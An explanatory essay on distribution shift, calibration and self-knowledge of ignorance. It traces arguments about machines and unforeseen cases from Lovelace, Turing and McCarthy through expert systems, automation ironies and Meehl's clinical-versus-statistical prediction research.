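# How prediction systems fail on situations absent from their training data, and how far people can recognise their own ignorance

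## What it means for a situation to be absent from the training data

Machine learning produces a computer program from examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. Banks use such programs to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals use them to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the chatbots of the 2020s are made the same way. These programs are often very accurate on cases that resemble their examples, but they can go badly wrong on others. In both situations the output is usually just a number, a label or a sentence, with nothing to show whether it is a guess.

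A long-standing argument holds that a person should decide, because no programmer can provide for what nobody has observed, whereas a person who meets something strange can at least notice that it is strange. The argument's strength depends on what counts as absent from the training data and on what it takes to recognise one's own ignorance.

### Fitting a predictor and testing it

A learned predictor is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns a guess about something unknown. For the pneumonia program, the description is an image and the guess is a diagnosis. Engineers choose a family of rules with adjustable numbers (the parameters) and a measure of how bad each wrong answer is (the loss). A fitting procedure then adjusts the parameters until the average loss over the examples is about as small as it can get. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook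 Dive into Deep Learning, explains that this average is a substitute for the average loss over every case that the source of the examples could produce, which nobody can compute.

That source is called the training distribution: the kinds of cases the examples were drawn from, and how often each kind occurs. If the X-rays came from one hospital, the training distribution includes that hospital's mix of patients, its machines, the season and its doctors' labelling habits, even if nobody recorded them.

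A program can do well on its own examples by memorising them, so engineers hold some back at random, fit the program on the rest and score it on the held-back examples. These are a fair sample of the source the data came from, so the score is a fair estimate of performance on future cases from that source. This reasoning does not extend to other sources. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the test as a kind of contract covering average performance on future data from the training distribution. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, writes that learning theory gives guarantees only when the training and test distributions are the same.

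A predictor's score on held-back data can be a poor guide to how well it works on a different population, as an experiment by D'Amour and colleagues shows. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from the genetic records of the UK Biobank, a British medical database. The predictors differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants represented each cluster. They all scored about equally well on held-back British records, but their scores varied much more on people outside the study's "British" group. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so the British scores were almost no help in identifying which predictors would work best on other people.

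### A straight line through a curve

In a simple example of the problem, the true relationship is y = x², the examples have x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the family of rules is straight lines. The slope that minimises the squared error is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, or (1/4 − 1/6) ÷ (1/12) = 1. The line must also pass through the averages, 1/2 for x and 1/3 for y, so it is y = x − 1/6. Between 0 and 1, its root-mean-square error is √(1/180), about 0.07, and its largest error is 1/6.

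At x = 3 the true value is 9, but the line predicts 2.83, an error more than 80 times the typical one. Testing on more held-out examples between 0 and 1 would not have revealed this, because each test would have given 0.07 again. Predicting outside the range of the examples, rather than between them, is called extrapolation.

The line runs too low at both ends of the range and too high in the middle. This pattern shows that the true relationship curves within the range, but not what happens at x = 3. Suppose instead that y follows x² up to x = 1 and then rises in a straight line to 2.83 at x = 3. The examples, the fitted line and the 0.07 error would be the same, but the line's prediction at 3 would be exactly right. A learner that fitted parabolas would now be wrong at 3, although it would have been right if y had continued to follow x². The prediction at 3 therefore depends on the assumption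 built into the learner, and theorems from the 1990s establish in general that data alone cannot settle unseen cases.

Real forecasting models have the same weakness. A standard model of an epidemic has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a patient stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and as D'Amour and colleagues point out, the early data determine only that difference. An epidemic with β = 0.4 and D = 5 and one with β = 1.2 and D = 1 both grow at 0.2 per day, but the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first and about 1.5% at the peak of the second. In their simulations, the forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

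### Support, and three kinds of shift

"Absent from the training data" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, a case is absent when it lies outside the support of the training distribution, as x = 3 does above. The support is the set of cases to which the distribution gives any probability. The looser term, out-of-distribution, covers cases that the training distribution would produce rarely or never. The loose sense matters in practice because finite records miss some events that their source could have produced. A flood with a one in a thousand chance each year has a 95% chance of not appearing in fifty years of records. Such an event, physically possible but too rare to appear in the records, is called a gray swan.

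Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is used on. Researchers write x for the input and y for the outcome, and classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of x and y changes.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but its pixels are unlike anything in the training examples. The book also describes a start-up that its authors once advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It took its healthy samples from university students because it had too few healthy volunteers of the right age. A classifier could easily have separated the two groups by age, hormones, diet and many other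 differences besides the disease, but this would not have helped it diagnose real patients.

A label shift changes how often each outcome occurs but not what each outcome looks like. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained on summer X-rays and used in winter, when the disease is more common. To use invented numbers, suppose a certain shadow is ten times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. If 2% of summer patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 17% chance of having it. If 10% of winter patients have it, the chance is 53%. A model that still gives 17% in winter underestimates the risk because it assumes the summer rate.

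The third kind, concept shift, changes the relation between input and answer, so that the same input calls for a different answer. In the United States, for example, a word that means any fizzy drink in one region may mean a particular one in another. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) cites a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any learner, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method can withstand arbitrary changes in that relation. If the inputs stay the same, a program that sees only the inputs cannot detect the change.

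Engineers can often correct for a covariate shift if the new cases lie within the support of the training distribution. The standard method weights each training example by how much more common its kind has become. If night scenes make up 1% of a driving system's training examples but half of the scenes it encounters on the road, each night example counts fifty times. If the training distribution has no night scenes, the formula divides by zero and there are no night examples to weight. Whether new cases lie within the support therefore matters more than whether a shift has occurred. More weight or more data of the same sort can help within the support, but predictions outside it depend on the learner's assumptions.

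### Three ways of knowing one's own ignorance

A system that will inevitably fail sometimes would do less harm if its confidence dropped when it was about to fail. But "knowing that one does not know" covers several abilities, and a person or program can have some but not others.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) defines an observer who reports 75% confidence over many questions as calibrated if 75% of those answers are correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well an observer's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is 1 when the separation is perfect and 0.5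 when confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

Suppose it rains on 70% of days in a town and the forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated. But if we treat each forecast as the answer "rain", held with 70% confidence, her sensitivity is zero, because she is equally confident on the days she is right and the days she is wrong. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, describes the long-run frequency of rain as perfectly calibrated but useful only as a reference.

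A second forecaster says 90% on half the days and 50% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. He is also calibrated, but his sensitivity is about 0.74. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, reflects this difference, and lower scores are better. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the standard breakdown of the score as the variance of the outcomes, plus a term for miscalibration, minus a term for sorting the days into groups with different rates of rain. The first forecaster scores 0.21 + 0 − 0 = 0.21 and the second scores 0.21 + 0 − 0.04 = 0.17.

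A person can also be poorly calibrated but good at distinguishing her right answers from her wrong ones. Fleming and Lau imagine a quiz-taker who gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, and gets 60% right. She is far too confident, but anyone who knew her habit could identify every mistake. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that engineers can often correct calibration after training by remapping the scores, while improving sensitivity usually requires changes to the model or its training. A remapping that keeps the scores in order can turn the quiz-taker's 80% into 10%, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones for a forecaster who always says 70%.

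The last ability is acting on doubt by abstaining, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to someone else. This depends on sensitivity. The forecaster who always says 70% can only abstain every day or never, because her forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. Her colleague can abstain on his 50% days and be right on nine in ten of the others. *System Switch* (2026) examined this ability in fast decision models that should pass hard questions to slower reasoning. Among the models with no training for the task, the two best calibrated ranked only in the middle for sensitivity.

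Abstaining also has drawbacks, as Dietterich's team at Oregon State University found after training a vision system to sort stream insects into 54 groups. The system did well on images held back from training. But real stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and other creatures, and the system had to assign each of these to one of the 54 groups. The team tried having it abstain when its confidence was low. At the setting that balanced the two kinds of error, the system rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects as novel and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects as familiar insects.

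A single confidence figure combines uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. A coin that has come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses deserves a 50% forecast, and so does a bent coin that nobody has tossed. The uncertainty about the first coin is due to chance, so more tosses will not reduce it. The uncertainty about the bent coin is largely epistemic, and a few hundred tosses would remove most of it. In the straight-line example, chance plays no part, so the whole error at x = 3 comes from lack of knowledge, and one observation there would reveal it. A program should report epistemic uncertainty for an unfamiliar case, but it may report none if it has learned only how often outcomes vary among familiar cases.

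### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument for leaving strange cases to people runs as follows.

1. A computer system contains only what its makers or its training data supplied.
2. Novel situations arise that are in neither.
3. The system therefore fails in those situations.
4. People can notice that a situation is novel and that they do not know the answer.
5. People should therefore decide such cases.

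The second premise is the safest. Dietterich traces it to an old problem in artificial intelligence, that it is impossible to list every condition an action depends on. For example, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and no potato in the tail pipe to start. The third premise does not follow from the first two. The fitted line contained nothing about x = 3 and still gave the right answer in one of the two worlds. How often and how badly systems fail on novel cases has to be measured.

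The fourth premise is about human sensitivity, so it requires people's confidence to drop on the particular cases where they are wrong. Good calibration on average would not establish this, and even there the typical finding is overconfidence, according to Fleming and Lau.

The step from there to the conclusion relies on an unstated assumption that a person who notices a case is new will then judge it better than the system would. A radiologist may rightly recognise that she has never seen a certain shadow before and still guess worse than the program. The five steps also don't show that a person has to be the one who notices. A program that could reliably flag unfamiliar inputs could hand over the case itself, and we would then need to know whether it or the radiologist was better at recognising unfamiliar cases.

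## Hand-written programs and the cases their authors never saw, 1843 to the 1980s

The first step of that argument, that a computer contains only what people supplied, predates the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned against exaggerating its powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order.

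In an earlier note, Lovelace wrote that the engine could solve a formula nobody had solved before, provided that people knew the series of operations needed. She thought the value of this might be almost incalculable. Her example was the Moon, whose irregular motion astronomers described with about 295 coefficients. The people who had calculated them agreed exactly on only 101, and she expected the engine to remove the errors of arithmetic.

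### Turing's replies

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper in which he proposed testing machines by conversation. He argued that although Lovelace had seen no evidence that a machine could learn, this didn't prove that no machine could. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learned.

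Turing also took up a weaker version of Lovelace's claim, that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, because people do not see at once everything that follows from the facts they accept. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, so it would be strange to describe its behaviour as "what we know how to order it to do".

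Turing also discussed "the argument from informality of behaviour", which holds that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what they should do in every situation. For example, a rule might be to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both come on together. Stopping may seem safest, but that decision may lead to some further difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct to cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights, but he rejected the conclusion that people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which are instructions a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature applied to the body, such as that a man who is pinched will squeak. People could lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour.

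Failing to find such laws would not show that none exist, either. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. The program followed fixed rules, but he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried. An observer of that machine is in the same position as the learner that fitted a straight line between 0 and 1 and had to guess the value at 3.

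### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, turned Turing's traffic-light difficulty into a technical problem that researchers call the qualification problem. For example, a list of the conditions needed for a car to start would miss the potato in the tail pipe. McCarthy illustrated the problem with a well-known puzzle in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of his 1980 paper on circumscription. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and if the missionaries are outnumbered on either bank, the cannibals eat them.

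The usual program for this puzzle describes each situation by the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. That allows 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 situations, some of them fatal, and a search through them soon finds a way across in eleven trips. McCarthy then imagined giving the puzzle to a person who proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, since nobody has said there isn't one. If the puzzle-setter rules out bridges, the person suggests a helicopter. When he hears the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

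None of the 32 situations includes a leaking boat, and the program has no way to describe one. In the straight-line example, x = 3 was also missing, but the program could at least accept 3 as an input.

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out the related frame problem, which is how to state concisely what an action leaves unchanged. Rowing across a river doesn't change the total number of missionaries or the capacity of the boat, but a program that reasons by strict logic can't assume this unless somebody has written it down. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, programmers might need up to 100,000 statements that a particular action does not affect a particular fact. Nobody can list all of an action's consequences either, which researchers call the ramification problem and Dietterich describes as the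 mirror image of the qualification problem.

McCarthy's remedy was default reasoning, which means drawing the normal conclusion unless something is known to prevent it. The programmer writes a single rule, that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, instead of listing leaks, missing oars and monsters. A procedure McCarthy called circumscription then adds the assumption that the only things preventing the crossing are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If the facts include no obstacle, the program concludes that the boat can cross. If somebody adds that the boat leaks, and that a leak prevents crossing, the program withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added.

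McCarthy thought probabilities would not solve this problem, because people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they think of sea monsters and so have not estimated how likely they are.

Default reasoning lets programmers write a usable rule without listing every exception, but it is much less help in noticing one. A program that assumes the boat is sound will launch a leaking one without warning unless it has been given both the fact about the leak and a rule connecting leaks with crossing. McCarthy wrote that circumscription is a rule of inference in puzzles but only a rule of conjecture in life.

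Defaults were also hard to state correctly. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale published a small example that existing methods couldn't handle. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. The default is that facts stay as they are. The program should conclude that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies, which breaks the default once, because Fred stops being alive. But a story in which the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives also breaks the default only once. The rule of assuming as few exceptions as possible therefore couldn't choose between the two stories. Researchers later found ways to exclude the second one.

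### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

An author may also leave something out because the people who know it cannot put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. We can recognise a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. A cyclist stays upright by steering in a curve towards the side on which she is falling. For a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. If Polanyi was right, a programmer who interviewed experts would learn only part of what they know, even about cases they see every day.

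Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who became the field's best-known critic, went further in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), arguing that any rule about human affairs holds only when other things are equal. A second rule can say when the first one applies, but that rule needs its own conditions, and so on without end. In his view, people avoid this regress because they are already involved in a situation, with a body and purposes that make some facts matter and leave others unnoticed. He accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics but denied that this gives programmers any rules at the level they write in, so he thought they could take little comfort from Turing's distinction.

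Dreyfus's account of why hand-written rules break down has held up well, but he was less accurate about what machines could do without human understanding. In a 1965 report he scorned the chess programs of the day. Two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that searched large numbers of possible continuations without a human player's sense of what matters.

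Polanyi's point also has limits. A doctor who can't explain how she recognises pneumonia can still label 10,000 X-rays, and a program can learn from those labels without an explanation.

### Expert systems at the edge of their field

During the 1970s and 1980s, companies and universities tested hand-written knowledge on a large scale by building expert systems. These programs encoded specialists' knowledge of one narrow field, usually as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. In a blinded trial that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members.

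The medical program MYCIN linked symptoms directly to diseases. In their review *Expert Systems* (1986), Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, who had built such programs, note that it had no model of the body, of how diseases cause symptoms or of how treatments work. They add that these systems often contained no statement of the limits of their knowledge. McCarthy gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If a physician entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of diarrhoea long before the two weeks were up. McCarthy expected the physician to know this and treat the diarrhoea, so using MYCIN safely depended on medical knowledge that the program lacked.

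The builders described the weakness openly. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) write that a major limitation of large software is its brittleness when it meets problems "that were not foreseen by its builders". They quote McCarthy's 1983 remark that expert systems usually do not recognise their own limitations. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) compare such a system to a high plateau with a cliff at its edge. They write that people's competence also runs out, but more gradually and over a wider area. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on what she knows about leaks in water pipes, and finally on switching the circuit off and on.

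Their 1987 paper is also a source for a story, often repeated as fact, in which a program for diagnosing skin diseases examined a rusty car and diagnosed measles. They only imagine what such a program "might decide", and they name no program and report no session. The example explains how a system without a concept of "patient" could go wrong, but it is not evidence that one did. McCarthy's cholera case is better evidence because it concerns a real program and a question within medicine, where a user might easily have trusted the answer.

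Expert systems were still useful despite these failures. R1, later called XCON, checked orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers and worked out how to assemble the parts. Bobrow and colleagues report that its first prototype, tested in early 1980, had about 750 rules and made many mistakes. A team sorted the reported problems into categories, including missing knowledge, and assigned people to correct them. The system grew to about 3,500 rules and configured more than 97% of VAX-11 orders. About 35% of the added rules dealt with new types of machine. R1's developers could not foresee every case, but they could add most of the missing ones later, because a mistake usually just delayed a delivery and the customer's next order was much like the last.

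Another system in the same review, Pride, helped Xerox engineers design the paper paths in copiers. Its builders assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing. When a design broke one of the program's constraints and the built-in advice could not repair it, the program prompted the engineer for instructions, an early form of abstention. This worked only for problems covered by a written constraint, so the program would have missed kinds of flaws that nobody had foreseen.

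Lenat's answer was to write down common sense itself. He began the Cyc project in the mid-1980s, planning to spend a decade encoding facts that encyclopedia writers assume readers know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. A program could then fall back on general knowledge or draw analogies when its specialist rules ran out. The project went on for decades and collected millions of items, which widened the range of situations the program could handle but gave it no reliable way to tell when a situation fell outside that range. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) concludes that this line of research never produced a robust system with common sense, and attributes this to an almost exclusive focus on what a program must know, at the expense of how common sense works as a whole.

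### Where the programmer argument breaks down

Much of this history supports the claim that programmers leave things out. The further claim, that a program must fail on whatever its author never observed, is true of a program that is a table of cases and answers. Such a program has no answer for a case missing from the table or, if the table has a default entry, gives every missing case the same answer.

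A program that applies a general law, by contrast, can handle cases its author never saw. A program that multiplies two twenty-digit numbers works for all of the roughly 10⁴⁰ possible pairs, almost none of which anyone has seen, because it contains the procedure for multiplication. Laws of nature extend to new cases in the same way. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravitation to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and calculated where an unknown planet must be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position he calculated. Weather models that solve the equations of physics can likewise simulate a storm stronger than any on record.

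Laws can also fail in new cases. Le Verrier later found that Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, and in 1859 he proposed that unseen matter, perhaps another planet, lay closer to the Sun. Observers searched for decades, but there was no such planet. In 1915 Einstein showed that the discrepancy, about 43 seconds of arc per century, came from Newton's law itself. Le Verrier had applied the same law with equal skill when he correctly predicted Neptune, and nothing in his calculations distinguished the correct prediction from the mistaken one. The cases already observed may not show where a law stops being accurate.

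Search and learning also take a program beyond its author's experience. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a draughts-playing program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. One version adjusted the weights itself to narrow the gap between a position's immediate score and the score obtained by looking further ahead. Samuel reported that after 8 or 10 hours of play such a program could play better than the person who wrote it.

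Samuel nevertheless agreed with Lovelace. In a 1960 reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared that machines might escape their makers' control, he wrote that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. Every move his program made did follow from the rules, features and learning procedure he had supplied, together with the games played, even though many of those moves answered positions he had never seen and would have misjudged. The programmer argument wrongly assumes that a program containing only what people put into it can handle only the cases they have seen.

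Draughts is a favourable case, though, because its rules determine every position that can occur. A new position is still made of familiar squares and pieces. Samuel also chose the features that his program used to evaluate positions. Learning helped the program handle positions he had not anticipated, but it could only change the weights of those features and could not invent one that he had overlooked.

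### The operator who is left with the rest

The last two steps of the argument are that people notice when a situation is new, and that they should therefore be the ones to decide what to do. In a short paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what this requires of the operators of chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can specify, often because they regard operators as unreliable. The operators are then left with the least predictable work, which is to do the tasks that the designers couldn't think how to automate and to take over when the automatic system fails.

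Automation also removes the practice that work depends on. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator may be clumsy when he takes control, and he takes control only when something is wrong. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and this knowledge also fades. Bainbridge observed that the first generation of automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

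The operator may not notice the problem in time. Vigilance experiments had found that even motivated people can't keep effective watch for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they occur.

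Bainbridge recommended regular manual practice and simulator training, but she noted that simulators cannot prepare operators for faults that the system's designers did not foresee. Written procedures have the same gaps, so she thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, might require the greatest investment in training.

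Her paper draws on a few scattered studies and doesn't measure how much skill operators lose. Its main argument is that people learn to handle strange cases through experience, and a system that takes over the ordinary cases also takes away that experience. Leaving the strange cases to people is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks, unless somebody pays to maintain their skills.

### The collector of data in the programmer's place

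Machine learning removed the need to write a rule for every case, but the old argument about overlooked cases soon returned, now applied to the people who gather the examples. They can't collect examples of what hasn't happened yet, and they may not notice a feature that all their examples share. In Mind Matters' *The Greatest Threat We Face From AI* (2019), the engineer Robert Marks describes a program that had learned to detect wolves by the snow behind them. He also repeats a story, which he notes others have disputed, about a military program that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Marks calls the greatest threat from artificial intelligence "the thing that never occurred to the programmer", although in the wolf example the oversight was in the choice of pictures.

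A bolder version appeared on the same website, Mind Matters, in 2024. In *What Computers Can't Know*, Eric Holloway argues that computers, unlike people, can never "expect the unexpected", and that mathematics proves it. His proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No program can calculate this for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print an object whose complexity exceeded the short program's own length. The short program would then be shorter than the shortest program that produces the object, which is a contradiction. Holloway equates complexity with unexpectedness and concludes that a computer can never tell whether something is unexpected. By 2025 people were making a similar claim about chatbots, that they cannot go beyond their data.

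The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses would surprise nobody, even though it almost certainly has high complexity, while 1,000 heads in a row would astonish anyone despite having very low complexity. Surprise depends on what an observer had reason to expect, and a program can use its training examples to estimate how improbable an input is without calculating Kolmogorov complexity. Its estimates may be poor, as they were for the stream insects, but the theorem doesn't determine how often they are wrong. The theorem also doesn't show that people have an advantage, since Holloway offers no evidence that they can calculate what a computer cannot. Since the 1950s, psychologists had been measuring whether people recognise the unexpected better than a formula does.

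## Experts, formulas and knowing what one does not know, 1954 to 2012

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book comparing two ways of making a forecast about a person. A psychiatrist, a parole board or an admissions committee can read the file, perhaps interview the person, and form an opinion. Or a clerk can put a few facts from the file into a formula or a table and read off the answer. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods on the same task. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, after a correction to one study that Meehl had scored in the experts' favour.

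The formulas were simple, and the experts often had more information. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists predicted the same outcomes. They were slightly better than the count at identifying who would succeed on parole and much worse at identifying who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count could be used to predict every one. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' forecasts of first-year grades with a formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades. The counsellors also had personality and interest tests and an interview. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

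### The broken leg

Meehl nevertheless described a case in which people should ignore the formula. In a 1957 paper he imagined an equation that gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are so rare that the 750 cases used to build and check the equation included none, so the equation has no term for them. Psychologists now use "broken-leg case" to mean one in which a rare fact, absent from the formula's inputs, plainly overturns its prediction.

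Like the formula, the doctor has no records of professors with broken legs. But she knows that such injuries keep people at home and that going to the cinema requires moving around, and she applies this general knowledge to a case she may never have seen. The formula contains only the relations between its inputs and past attendance.

The broken-leg example is persuasive because the reader already knows that the leg is broken and that it matters. In practice, an expert has to decide which of many unusual facts justify overriding the formula. With a yes-or-no forecast, overriding raises accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and that 10 of its 200 errors come from facts like the broken leg, which the expert always spots. If she overrides only those 10, she gets 810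 right. If she also overrides 100 other cases that look unusual, and the formula was right in 80 of them, she corrects 20 answers but gets 80 others wrong, which lowers her total to 750.

In real studies, experts tended to override formulas too often. In 1984 Dano Leli and Susan Filskov had clinicians diagnose progressive brain disease from intelligence-test results. A formula got 83% of new cases right, while experienced clinicians got 58% and inexperienced ones 63%. When other clinicians could see the formula's answer, the experienced group reached 75% and the inexperienced group 68%, so both would have done better by copying it. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed such results in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians see too many exceptions, so they spoil more of a formula's conclusions than they correct. They suggested that clinicians who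 overrode the formula more sparingly might beat it, but nobody had tested this adequately. Field studies of people using modern algorithms began to supply better evidence some thirty years later.

### What the tallies measured

By 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl had counted nearly 100 comparisons of experts with formulas, and in almost all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. The largest review covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, from diagnosis to business failure. Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if the difference was large enough to matter, for example 60% of predictions right against 50%. By that rule the formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two were about even in the other 64. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, and an expert's training or experience made little difference. In most of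 the studies the experts had all of the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more information than the experts. William Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

One reason formulas do better than experts is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg reported a study in which 29 psychologists judged from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, and in most cases the formula diagnosed the patients more accurately than the psychologist did. The formula applied the psychologist's habits without the lapses of attention and changes of mind.

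These comparisons provide much less evidence about strange cases than about ordinary ones. They scored each method by its average over many cases, usually from the kind of population the formula was designed for. If one case in 750 had involved a broken leg, an expert who spotted it would have gained about 0.13 percentage points, too little to affect the result. Grove and Meehl also excluded some comparisons in which the experts could reserve judgement but the formula had to answer every time, since the experts might have won by skipping the hardest cases. This was fair for comparing accuracy, but it removed evidence on whether the experts knew which cases to skip.

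Clinicians had raised a similar worry, that a formula from another hospital might not suit their own patients. Grove and Meehl replied that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several places, it can lose 10% in a new one and still be ahead. They added that clinicians, too, bring habits from wherever they trained. The reply is reasonable for moderate differences between patients, but it assumes, as they acknowledge, that the new patients are not extremely unlike the old ones, which cannot be assumed about a case absent from the training data.

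*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook last updated in 2025, raises a different doubt, based on other research suggesting that people judge well with simple rules of thumb when they face familiar problems in a familiar form. The contests may put clinicians in unnatural conditions, or clinical work may lack whatever makes rules of thumb succeed elsewhere, but the notebook does not settle the question.

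### The feeling of knowing

An expert who is less accurate than a formula on average could still be useful if she knew when she was likely to be wrong. Psychologists studied this kind of self-knowledge mostly with quiz questions. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, ran two small experiments, with 22 and 16 people. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), who call this work the first empirical research on the subject, describe its design. People first tried to recall the answer to a question such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" If they failed, they judged whether they would recognise the answer, and then chose from four options. Hart found that these judgements predicted fairly well which answers people would recognise, so people had some information about what was in their memory even when they could not retrieve it.

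People's feeling of knowing was least useful when they had answered a question wrongly, which is when they most needed it. Nelson and colleagues separated these questions from ones people had left blank. For the blanks, a stronger feeling of knowing went with substantially better performance later, but for the wrong answers the relationship disappeared or reversed.

Koriat (1995) proposed that people's feeling of knowing an answer they cannot recall depends on how much comes to mind when they search for it, not on inspecting the missing memory itself. He sorted general-knowledge questions by how often they prompted an answer and how often those answers were right. The feeling grew stronger with the amount that came to mind, whether or not people could later recognise the correct answer. It predicted recognition for questions that mostly prompted right answers, but the correlation was zero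 or negative for questions that mostly prompted wrong ones. Asking for the capital of Australia is a familiar example of the second kind, because Sydney comes to mind so easily.

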